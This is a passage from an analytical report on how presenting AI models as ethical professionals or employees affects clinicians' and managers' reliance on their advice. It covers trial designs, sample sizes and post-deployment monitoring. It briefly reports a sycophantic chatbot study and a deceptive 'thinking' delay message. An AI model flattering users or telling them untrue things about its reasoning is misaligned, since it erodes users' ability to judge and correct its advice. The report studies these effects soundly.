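Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but not the managers' organisations, so their experiment can't show that putting an AI agent on the chart makes managers careless. Organisations with agents on the chart tended to be larger, and more of them were in technology and finance. Their respondents were also more junior, with 43% below director level compared with 30% elsewhere. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did, but they report no such check for seniority.

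The subgroup is also small. If it made up 23% of the experiment, as it did of the survey, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), says the researchers balanced the groups by field, frequency of reviewing and AI use, but it does not mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team chose this comparison before seeing the data. The team did have a reason to make it, since a job title for software is more believable where the employer has made such titles official.

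By a rough calculation, a gap at least this large between the two kinds of organisation would arise by chance about 3% of the time for F1 and about 0.4% of the time for review requests. Wiles and colleagues examined four characteristics, and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons is to multiply by four, which gives about 12% and 1.6%. The rise in review requests is therefore fairly solid, but the loss of accuracy needs to be replicated. The evidence for a shift in responsibility is weaker still, because the gaps between organisations in blame for oneself and for the AI both missed the usual 5% threshold even before correction.

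The descriptions differed in length of service as well as job title. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" their tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more closely than an established colleague, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check his drafts less accurately than the tool's.

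Most readers have probably seen a simpler version of the result. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports for *Fortune* that participants who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors, but does not mention that this held only in a subgroup. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) drew on the same study in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, and their employer's notice of the article reports 18% fewer errors, also without mentioning the subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that the overall differences were insignificant. On this evidence, a hospital with no AI agents on its org chart has no reason to expect that using the word "employee" will reduce accuracy.

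### From a job title to professional ethics

Giving an AI a professional role and giving it professional ethics both encourage users to see it as a colleague with its own duties. If a job title alone can make some managers feel less responsible for a draft, a reputation for integrity might do the same.

But ALEX-3 had a title without any built-in professional ethics. Its drafts were identical to the tool's, whereas an ethically designed model should write a different draft, perhaps noting that one line of income is a single grant. The experiment is therefore evidence about how presenting AI as a colleague affects checking, not about whether candour helps managers find errors. ALEX-3 was also presented as a subordinate, whose work a manager expects to correct. People may be less willing to correct a model that seems like a fellow professional, or its talk of duty may remind them of their own.

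The most useful part of the analogy may be its limit to certain organisations. Suppose two hospitals buy the same ethically trained model. One installs it quietly, and the other names it in policy as a member of the finance team, bound by the hospital's code. If such a description influences managers because it is official, the second hospital has more reason to worry about how well its managers check the model's work.

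### Forecasts after talking to ChatGPT or to colleagues

Managers also ask AI questions whose answers nobody can look up. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the AI chipmaker Nvidia and predicted its price a month ahead. Each first made a private forecast. Half could then consult ChatGPT, while the other half talked to their peers (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

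Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers instead became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Everyone had committed to a forecast beforehand, so the comparison shows how people changed their minds.

The accuracy result rests on one company's shares over one month. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply, the ChatGPT group's optimistic forecasts could have been accurate. The growth in confidence is more informative, because no adviser can know a share price a month ahead, so talking to one gives little reason to feel surer. General practitioners in the skin-lesion study also grew more confident after wrong advice. This similarity is more interesting because the two experiments differ in nearly everything else, but two studies are still limited evidence.

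A professional adviser in this case would clearly have a duty to tell the client that a one-month forecast is mostly guesswork. A model trained to do so might have sobered participants as their peers did. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives some reason to hope so, because people responded when a model's wording expressed doubt. Parra-Moyano and colleagues did not test such a model. They also did not give participants advice that was known to be right or wrong, so their result can't be used to calculate rates of overreliance and underreliance.

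### Penalties for overriding AI

The problem includes both how managers respond to AI and how they judge their staff's responses to it. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam studied these judgements in a laboratory experiment that Workplace Journal (2025) reported and a press release on ResponseSource describes in more detail. Decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI system and could follow it or use their own judgement. People in the role of manager then set the decision-makers' bonuses. In different conditions, the managers could see all of the recommendations, just one or none.

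In a laboratory experiment, managers paid smaller bonuses to decision-makers who departed from the AI's recommendation, even when doing so led to a better result. The press release concludes that many organisations rely too much on AI, but a laboratory experiment can't establish that. The release also doesn't state how much smaller the bonuses were.

Penalising a successful override can be reasonable. If a system is right nine times in ten and a worker's objections are right half the time, one good outcome may be luck, and a manager who rewarded it would encourage worse decisions later. But according to the press release, managers also wanted people to follow advice that was less likely to turn out well, which is harder to defend.

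A worker may accept advice she distrusts because she expects a smaller bonus if she disagrees, just as a physician may accept it for fear of a lawsuit. A hospital can change how it awards bonuses, but it has little influence over what jurors decide.

Ethical design could make the penalty worse. Overriding a budgeting tool looks like a difference of opinion about numbers, but if the hospital has described the tool as fair and principled, overriding it could look like a lapse of character. The staff member who was right about the grant would then have more to lose by mentioning it. Nobody has tested this, but the experimental set-up could do so by changing only how the managers learn about the system.

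### Hiring, dismissal and claims of fairness

None of these three experiments asked managers to hire or dismiss anyone. The closest task involved job descriptions, in the study by Wiles and colleagues. That study's accuracy score counts every error equally, so a wrong salary would count as much as a requirement that unfairly excluded disabled applicants.

Results about budgets may be a poor guide to hiring decisions, because a manager who is told a shortlist is fair can err in two opposite ways. She may trust the vendor's promise and stop looking for bias, or she may override a fair shortlist because of her own prejudice. More corrections by an attentive manager usually improve a budget, but more overrides in hiring could mean better scrutiny or more discrimination, so an evaluator has to check which candidates gained and lost by them.

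The right answer is also harder to establish. A manager can check a grant against the award letter, but she will never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing applications whose merits they set in advance, much as studies of clinicians use written cases.

### Warnings that disappear on the way up

Even a candid model can help only the people who read its output. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a decision in which an analyst makes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the assumptions and doubts in the analyst's assessment may be gone by the end. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition".

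The hospital budget could go wrong if the model's output includes a note that the grant is a single payment, a finance officer leaves the note out of a two-page summary, and the manager approves a total that depends on the grant's renewal. A test of the model would show that it had met its duty of candour, and a test of the manager would show that she had accepted wrong advice, but neither would reveal that the summary had omitted the note. Hill's paper is theoretical and has no measurements, but it gives a reason to expect a model's expressions of doubt to help less in management than at the bedside, where the physician who reads the warning is more often the one who orders the drug.

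### What carries over between clinicians and managers

Managers and clinicians tend to differ in ways that affect how they use AI and what happens when they use it badly. Some people are both, such as a ward manager who is also a registered nurse.

| | Clinicians | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The profession's own, with duties to patients | The law, the employer's policy and any code from another profession |
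| Licence | A regulator can restrict or withdraw it | None for management as such |
| Feedback about errors | Within minutes for some treatments, and never for some missed diagnoses | Often months later, mixed with other causes |
| Personal liability | Malpractice claims and disciplinary proceedings | The employer usually faces the claim, while the manager risks a bonus, a promotion or her job |

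Since management has no binding code, "follows professional ethics" means less to managers than to physicians, and managers have less to compare a model's conduct with. A physician may notice that a model failed to ask about consent because she would have asked herself. A manager is more likely to judge a model's integrity by its tone, which would start a halo effect. This is a guess based on the difference in training, and an easy way to check it would be to ask both groups to spot breaches in the same kind of transcript.

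The evidence on feedback applies best to managers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians learned the result of each treatment immediately and still believed in a useless drug after 60 patients. A manager who learns of a budget shortfall at year end, when prices and staffing have also changed, is much less likely to trace it to the model. Experience partly protected radiologists, and it should protect managers to the extent that they look at the accounts and know what should be in them.

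Acceptance rates should not be generalized beyond the settings in which researchers measured them. Nurses and physicians accepted 50% of wrong recommendations in a task with two possible responses and errors in half the cases, whereas a budget review has many lines and few errors. The findings on mock jurors do not transfer to managers either, because they depend on malpractice law. The bonus experiment is a better guide to why a manager might follow advice she does not believe.

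Some of the management evidence may apply to clinicians. Physicians increasingly sign letters and notes that AI has drafted, which is more like approving a budget than choosing between adenosine and verapamil. A hospital that lists an AI scribe as a member of the ward team should check whether physicians catch fewer errors in its notes, even if they remain careful about drugs. Personal liability might keep physicians more alert than the managers were, but it might also make them readier to request a second signature, and another physician in a busy department would then have to read the note.

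## Run a trial that separates ethics from the quality of advice

A hospital that wants to know what ethical design does to its staff's decisions can't simply compare a plain model with an ethically trained one, because the trained model may also give better or worse advice. A trial has to vary the model's conduct and the correctness of its advice independently. Researchers call this a factorial design. Bae and colleagues suggest one for empathic systems, in which the clinical scenario and the evidence stay the same while the style of communication and the correctness of the advice change. With professional ethics in place of empathy, the trial could run as follows:

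1. Write a set of cases and, for each, one right and one wrong recommendation.
2. Write every recommendation twice, once plainly and once as a model that follows the profession's code would put it.
3. Assign each participant at random to one version for the whole session.
4. Give each participant 20 cases, ten with right advice and ten with wrong, and let chance decide which cases get which.
5. Record the participant's decision and confidence before the advice appears, then again afterwards, and log which records they open in between.
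6. Ask about trust only after the last case, then explain the experiment.

A trial with managers can use draft budgets instead of patients and score each line item separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has a similar structure. Its 240 participants each saw one of four kinds of advice about used-car prices, while another factor varied from car to car.

Step 3 matters because people remember earlier cases. If a physician saw the ethical version in one case and the plain version in the next, her good opinion of the ethical version could carry over to the plain one, and the two would look more alike than they are. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows mathematically that randomly assigning help to individual decisions gives biased results when earlier help changes later decisions.

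Step 4 avoids the fixed order of right and wrong advice that Choudhury and colleagues used, which tied each error to a particular case.

### Keep the facts, length and confidence the same

In the case of the woman with asthma, some physicians in each group would see a recommendation for adenosine and others one for verapamil, with the same clinical reasons and stated confidence. The ethical version would add that the physician should explain the drug's unpleasant sensations and ask for the patient's consent. The plain version would need a passage of equal length that gives no clue to the error, perhaps on how to file the heart tracing. The asthma should be mentioned in both versions or in neither.

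Writers are poor judges of whether they have managed this, so other people should check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* had 42 people, who did not know what the researchers intended, read chatbot replies and identify the decision and the value behind each. The researchers required that they get both right at least 85% of the time, and that people who shared a reply's values be no more than 5% better at this than people who did not. A medical trial could have practising clinicians identify the ethical version and others rate how confident each text sounds.

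However, matching confidence removes any benefit of candour about likely errors, so researchers who want to test candour need a further group whose model expresses doubt. Those expressions of doubt should predict the model's errors only as well as the real product's do, because a model that expressed doubt before every mistake and at no other time would make the trial's results far too favourable.

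Asking for a decision before the advice can also change the result, since people may become attached to their first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by leaving two weeks between the two decisions. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then judged the images again with AI advice. About 7% of the assisted estimates replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one. The delay makes the first answer harder to remember, but some participants won't return, and people's judgements vary from week to week even without advice.

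### Add a group that gets only the claim

Users might respond to a model's conduct or merely to being told that it is ethical. To separate the two, the trial can add a label-only group, which sees the plain answers under a banner such as "This assistant follows your profession's code of ethics." The ethical group sees the same banner, and the plain group sees none. Comparing the plain and label-only groups then shows the effect of the claim, and comparing the label-only and ethical groups shows the effect of the conduct.

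*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that the label "AI" raised people's expectations of how well they would do in a simple movement task but did not improve their performance. The task had low stakes and involved no advice, so the result supports including the label-only group but doesn't predict how that group will respond.

The banner should stay on the screen throughout, as it did in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Otherwise, a weak result might mean only that people forgot it. The researchers in that study decided beforehand to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For the two stronger warnings, the data did not rule out a benefit that large on users' belief that they were in the right. A hospital that wants to conclude that a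 label is harmless should likewise decide beforehand how much harm it would tolerate.

The label-only group reads a false statement, so the trial needs approval from an ethics committee, and researchers should tell participants the truth before they leave.

### Decide what counts as right in an ethical case

Each recommendation needs separate marks for its medicine and its ethics, because advice can be medically right but ethically wrong. For example, surgery may be the right treatment for a child's broken elbow, but nobody with authority has consented to it. *PrinciplismQA* found that most models answered clinical dilemmas with technically correct information but failed to bring out the conflict between principles. Ethical advice is also harder to mark than a choice between adenosine and verapamil, which a guideline can settle.

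**Clear breaches of a code** are the easiest ethical cases to mark. The model might advise a physician to send a diagnosis to a patient's employer without consent, or advise a manager to record a one-off grant as annual income when the hospital's accounting policy forbids it. The researchers name the clause that the advice breaches, and two practitioners independently confirm that the clause applies and that the case doesn't fall under an exception.

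Expert panels can settle cases that no clause clearly covers, as long as the researchers report how far the experts agreed. Mugu and colleagues used the majority view of five physicians as the right answer, and agreement among the five was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chandak and colleagues chose dilemmas with two reasonable options and found agreement of only 0.24 among 25 physicians. Of the two sets of cases, only the first could reasonably serve as an answer key.

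A small panel can make a divided profession look united. If physicians were split evenly on a case, a random panel of five would have a 37.5% chance of agreeing by at least four to one. For a panel of 25, the chance of at least 80% agreement would be less than 0.5%. Researchers should therefore use a larger panel where they can, set the required level of agreement in advance and publish the vote on every case.

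Other AI models can't take the experts' place, because models with similar training may share the same mistake. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 ethical cases and found that pairs of models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time. The researchers wrote no answer key and state that their results do not establish ethical correctness.

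Contested cases need a different kind of score because they have no right answer to accept or reject. Researchers can instead record whether participants name the competing duties, look up the patient's wishes, consult a colleague and give a reason for their choice. Good contested cases take work to find. Chandak and colleagues had two physicians review each of 110 candidates, the second without seeing the first's opinion, and rejected 60.

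They can also measure the model's influence by having it recommend one option to half the participants and the other option to the rest. Suppose that 60% detain a psychiatric patient when the model recommends detention, and 40% do so when it recommends discharge. The model has moved decisions by 20 percentage points. If the ethical version moves them by 35 points, it is more persuasive in a case where neither recommendation deserves the extra influence. Contested cases should stay out of the calculation of sensitivity (*d′*) because nobody can count errors in them.

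### How many people the trial needs

The main danger is that ethical design makes people accept more wrong advice. Nurses and physicians accepted 50% of wrong recommendations in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, and a rise to 60% would be large enough to matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect, each group needs about 385 independent decisions about wrong advice:

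$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.5(1-0.5) + 0.6(1-0.6)\right]}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

Ten decisions by one physician are not independent, because some people accept nearly everything and others very little. Each extra decision from the same person therefore adds less information than a decision from someone new. If *m* is the number of such decisions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the total has to grow by this factor:

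$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, each group needs about 1,076 decisions, or 108 people. Three groups need 324 people, and a fourth to test candour brings the total to 432. The correlation is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it were 0.3, each group would need 143 people. Testing the label and the conduct separately gives two chances of a false positive, and the simplest correction raises the number of people per group from 108 to about 131.

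These numbers assume that half the advice is wrong. A more realistic error rate is expensive, because each person then provides fewer of the decisions that matter:

| Wrong recommendations per person | Error rate | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 108 |
| 5 of 25 | 20% | 139 |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 231 |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 385 |

The second row looks like the best compromise for most hospitals. It lowers the error rate a lot and requires about 30% more people.

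Existing studies of doctors are much smaller. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, had 35 participants who made 816 decisions, and it notes that this is in line with similar studies of experts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) recruited 20 doctors for each condition of its diagnosis task. A trial with 20 people per group, each seeing ten wrong recommendations, would have only about a 23% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence of safety. Several hospitals would probably have to recruit together.

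Researchers may also want to count only the cases in which someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice. That leaves fewer usable decisions, but 108 people per group should still be enough. Suppose physicians are right 74% of the time on their own, as the doctors in *Adjust for Trust* were, and the ethical version raises the share of right answers they give up from 20% to 30%. Detecting that increase takes about 90 people per group.

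### Reading the results

In the invented results below, the plain version has acceptance rates close to those of the nurses and physicians. The gap is the percentage of correct advice accepted minus the percentage of incorrect advice accepted. The interaction between the two factors is how much ethical design changes that gap.

| Result | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | Interaction | *d′* | Records opened | Competence rating (0 to 7) |
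|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 84% | 50% | 34 | – | 0.99 | 50% of cases | 4.5 |
| Ethical version, better discrimination | 88% | 38% | 50 | +16 | 1.48 | 61% | 4.6 |
| Ethical version, halo effect | 89% | 60% | 29 | −5 | 0.97 | 49% | 5.4 |
| Ethical version, responsibility shift | 85% | 60% | 25 | −9 | 0.78 | 29% | 4.5 |

When users get better at telling good advice from bad, as the developers' claim requires, overall acceptance falls from 67% to 63%. A developer who measured only how often users followed the model would conclude that ethics had made them trust it less.

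With a halo effect, the interaction is negative even though *d′* has hardly moved, because acceptance of right advice was already at 84% and had little room to rise. The percentage points alone would make users seem worse at recognising errors, so researchers should also test the interaction as a change in *d′*. The higher competence rating is the other sign of a halo.

A shift of responsibility produces the same 60% acceptance of wrong advice as the halo effect, but it can be distinguished by the drop in records opened and the unchanged competence rating. Real results may well reflect both.

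If the label-only group also accepts 59% of wrong advice, the claim causes nearly all the harm, and the hospital could keep the model and remove the banner. If the group accepts 51%, the harm comes from the answers themselves, and the developer would have to change how the model writes.

Researchers commonly make the mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the reasons that studies of interactions appear to succeed. In the halo example, a trial with 108 people per group would miss the five-point rise for right advice nearly half the time. The researchers might then report that ethics has an effect only when the advice is wrong, which the trial would not have shown.

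Detecting an interaction usually takes a larger sample than detecting a simple difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. Finding an interaction the same size as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people, and finding one half that size takes 16 times as many. But *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* stresses that the number depends on the interaction's shape. Better discrimination is comparatively easy to detect because it moves the two acceptance rates in opposite directions. In the example, 27 people per group would be enough to detect it if all decisions were independent, while detecting the fall in *d′* from a shift of responsibility would take about 137. A trial could therefore be large enough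 to confirm a benefit but too small to rule out a harm.

The published plan should say that the trial's main purpose is to test an interaction, which is whether ethics changes how people respond to errors. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* notes that many factorial trials have a different purpose, to test two treatments more efficiently than separate trials would, and that this approach depends on the treatments not affecting each other.

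### How such trials mislead

**Lay participants** are the easiest fault to spot because papers describe their samples. Raees and Papangelis found that about 45% of the studies they reviewed used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Unverified professionals are a subtler problem. *Adjust for Trust* recruited doctors online and excluded those whose unaided accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, since they might have lied about their qualifications. This check is sensible because advice could not have affected the unaided answers, but it may also exclude real doctors who were weak at the task and who may be the most likely to follow bad advice. A report should give results with and without the excluded participants, and compare participants' unaided accuracy with that of known practitioners.

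**An unrealistic error rate** in a trial can make users look more vigilant than they would be at work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), data labellers missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, when 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. If the same is true of AI errors, physicians will catch a larger share of them in a trial where half the advice is wrong than on a ward where one recommendation in 20 is wrong. A large difference between the trial's error rate and the model's measured error rate is a sign of this problem.

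The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed at an easy task than when it failed at a hard one. If researchers plant mistakes that any student would notice, they could therefore remove a halo effect that the product's real mistakes would leave intact. They can avoid this by using errors the model actually made.

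**Feedback after every case** teaches participants to distrust the model faster than they would in their normal work. They tend to accept less of its advice as the session goes on, especially after an error. Choudhury and colleagues gave this kind of feedback in their study, and trust declined from case to case in one series but not in the other. It is better to hold feedback until the end, or to give it to a random half of the participants in each group.

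**A lack of time pressure** is visible when a report mentions no time limit, or when participants spent far longer on a case than their colleagues do at work. Rosbach and colleagues limited pathologists' time on half of the images. Under pressure, the pathologists did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they relied on the AI more, and their estimates were further from the truth when it misled them. A trial that recorded only whether decisions were right or wrong would have missed this change. Choudhury and colleagues set a time limit for only one of their two sets of cases, so they could not separate the limit's effect from the effect of using different cases. A trial should limit each participant's time on some cases, chosen at random.

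A study with **trust ratings as the only outcome** reports that trust rose, but has no table showing how often participants accepted and rejected right and wrong advice. Readers should ask for those four counts for each group. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), lists measures that could accompany these counts, including how often clinicians agree with incorrect advice, how often they check independently and how long they take.

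A trial with a single session measures little more than users' first reactions. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect at any time into an immediate effect, which occurs on first use, and a habituation effect, which comes from earlier use. Suppose an ethical model raises acceptance of wrong advice by three points on the first day and by ten points after two months. Seven of those ten points are habituation, which a one-afternoon trial would miss. To measure both effects, they propose starting and stopping the system at different times for different people, although this takes more participants than a simple comparison of two groups.

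A trial in which every mistake is a recommendation will miss **errors of silence**, where the model fails to mention a problem. Karraz and Shahin propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. They have no data on how common this is, but the idea applies especially to an ethical model. A physician who has seen the model raise concerns about consent in five cases may assume there are none in the sixth because the model doesn't mention any. A few cases should therefore contain a problem that neither version mentions, so that researchers can check the log to see whether users of the ethical version are less likely to look for it.

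## Correct misplaced trust after deployment

Even a good trial shows only how people use one version of a model for a limited time. In daily use, staff form habits, vendors change the model, and physicians often never learn which recommendations were wrong. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring reliance after it introduces a system. It also needs to know which remedies correct too much trust and which correct too little.

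### What to track

The share of recommendations that users accept is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it doesn't show whether their trust is well placed. Suppose a model is right in 950 of every 1,000 cases. Physicians on one ward accept 95% of its right recommendations and 35% of its wrong ones, while physicians on another accept 92% of both. Both wards accept 92% of recommendations overall, but the first accepts about 18 wrong ones and the second accepts 46. The rate can also rise because the model improved or because staff stopped checking its recommendations.

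An audit can separate right advice from wrong by having reviewers judge a random sample of real recommendations without knowing what the user did with them. The sample has to include accepted advice, because a hospital that looks only at overrides and incident reports will miss the errors its staff accepted without noticing. Such errors are hard to find, though, since 100 accepted recommendations on the first ward would contain about two.

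Cases with known answers are more efficient. The hospital puts invented patients or budgets into training sessions and audits, pairs some with correct recommendations and others with the model's own past errors, and counts how often staff accept each kind. It must never plant errors in the records of real patients. If 50 physicians each judge two wrong recommendations in a quarter and accept 40% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so the hospital can detect only large changes from one quarter's results.

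Staff usually know when they are in a training session, and they may be more careful there. Comparing how much they check in training and in similar real cases shows the difference. If a physician opens the guideline in 80% of training cases but in 30% of similar real ones, her training results overstate how careful she is in practice.

The reason for each override needs to be recorded, as well as the number of overrides. One line from the user lets reviewers distinguish a physician who noticed the asthma from one who distrusts the system in general. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Xu, 2026) recommends keeping a record of what the model wrote and how the clinician changed it. This would also capture partial overrides, such as an edited letter.

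Some test cases should come with no AI advice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians who rely on automation for a long time may become worse at doing the task alone. They would also be worse at catching the model's errors. As in a trial, other test cases should contain a problem the model fails to mention. Karraz and Shahin point out that when a physician misses a diagnosis because the AI raised no alert, the incident report will show only the physician's omission. They expect the problem to grow with trust, since people who think highly of a detector are more reassured when it finds nothing.

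### Why an update needs a new baseline

Vendors revise language models often, and a specialist quoted by TechTarget recommends that health systems automate regular checks of the models' performance. Health systems also need a new baseline for staff reliance after each revision. If the new version is more accurate, staff may be right to accept more of its output. If it makes fewer but subtler errors, staff may accept a larger share of those errors without having become less careful. They may also trust the new version because of the old one's record.

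A hospital can separate changes in the model from changes in its staff with two sets of test cases. One set keeps the same advice from year to year, and the other contains errors that the updated model made. If staff do worse on the fixed set, they have become less able to tell good advice from bad. If they do worse only on the new errors, those errors are probably harder to spot. The fixed set has to be large enough that staff don't remember the answers.

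### Pay and feedback

Warnings on the flattering chatbot lowered trust in it without detectably changing its influence. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested a stronger intervention, combining payment for right answers with immediate feedback. The paper calls adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles, most of them with the option of consulting a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither payments nor feedback.

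Among people who consulted the chatbot, payments and feedback raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and the acceptance of right answers from 87.6% to 92.2%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, *d′*) therefore rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

Despite this gain, people who received payments and feedback still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers. They were right 46% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on the one question that each participant had to answer without AI. The figures for the other group were 31% and 42%. A faulty chatbot was thus associated with lower accuracy in both groups, and the drop was larger among people with payments and feedback, although a single unaided question per person makes this a rough comparison. Payments and feedback apparently made people think harder whether or not they had AI.

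The main difficulty for a hospital is that somebody has to know the right answer before giving feedback. Hospitals can seldom give immediate feedback on decisions about real patients or budgets, but they can easily give it on test cases. The experiment combined feedback with payment for accuracy, so it is unknown whether feedback would work alone. Before paying anyone for accuracy, a hospital should make sure that its managers don't penalise successful overrides.

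### Advice that adapts to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* changed what the assistant displayed according to how much the user trusted it at that moment. Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for simulated patients. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, decided again with advice from a simulated AI, learned the right answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

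When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, their trust in the AI predicted both accepting its wrong diagnoses and rejecting its right ones. In these cases, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the assistant argue for its answer when trust was below 5 and, when trust was above 8, give reasons the answer might be wrong. The ranges below cover three versions of the experiment, two with graduates and one with doctors.

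| What the assistant added | Error it was meant to reduce | Both errors together | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for its answer, at low trust | Right advice rejected: down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Reasons it might be wrong, at high trust | Wrong advice accepted: down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Either kind of explanation helped less when the assistant gave it every time, and always arguing for its answers made the doctors less accurate. The approach also worked on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is now old. Acceptance of wrong answers at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and rejection of right answers at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

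The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait. A plain ten-second pause when users' trust was high also reduced overreliance, although the researchers tested it only on the science questions. A physician who receives 60 recommendations a day would lose ten minutes if each one triggered the pause. A ten-second message telling users with low trust that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was also untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning, so an assistant bound by a duty of honesty could not use it.

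The harm from rejecting good advice is harder to judge because the study's combined measure gives the two error rates equal weight. If a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, accepting ten percentage points less of its wrong advice prevents five errors, while rejecting three points more of its right advice creates about 28. The trade is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does nearly six times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

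Users also have to keep rating their trust, because the researchers could not infer it well from the log (their best estimate correlated with the ratings at 0.51). The ratings concerned the AI's helpfulness, so they might not identify a physician who relies on an assistant because it seems principled. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may be justified when the model is much more accurate than the user.

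The method also conflicts with candour. Doctors with low or moderate trust never see the reasons why the advice could be wrong, although a professional adviser would owe every doctor those reasons. A hospital could reduce the conflict by letting anyone see the reasons on request and showing them automatically only to doctors with high trust. It should also tell staff that the assistant adapts to their ratings, as the paper recommends.

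### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is to make users commit to a decision before the advice appears. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompts of this kind reduced overreliance without making decisions less accurate. If accuracy stayed the same, participants must also have rejected some good advice. The results of Berger and colleagues suggest the same problem, since people who had decided first usually kept their wrong answers even when the advice was right.

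Deciding first also doesn't fully protect against misplaced trust. Every participant in *Adjust for Trust* decided first, yet doctors still accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. Karraz and Shahin add that a prompt attached to recommendations does nothing when the AI fails to raise an alert. A hospital could require an independent reading of every case, but that would use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

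These prompts therefore make most sense for dangerous decisions that staff rarely face, such as giving adenosine to someone with asthma. On a ward where physicians already ignore good advice, the prompts could worsen underreliance, so supporting explanations would be a better first choice.

### Keep people responsible

An ethical manner can make an AI system seem able to be held accountable for a mistake, as a job title may have done for the AI employee ALEX-3. Yang and Xu argue that even when a model is highly accurate, it can be unclear who wrote, endorsed or must answer for clinical information. They also argue that relying on individual clinicians to be vigilant is not enough, because clinicians work under time pressure.

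SmartBrief's *Healthcare AI's next challenge isn't adoption. It's reliability* observes that most health systems' contracts and bylaws were not written with AI errors in mind. A hospital can fill much of the gap by deciding in advance who answers for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Who answers for it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A physician orders adenosine although she had time to read about the asthma | The physician | What the model displayed and which records she opened |
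| Physicians have too little time to check recommendations | The manager who sets the workload | Caseloads and checking times |
| The hospital keeps a version that failed its tests | The executive who approved it | Test results and the date of the decision |
| An update changes the advice without notice | The vendor, under its contract | Version numbers and notices |
| A summary omits the note that a grant is a single payment | The finance officer who wrote it | The original draft and later edits |

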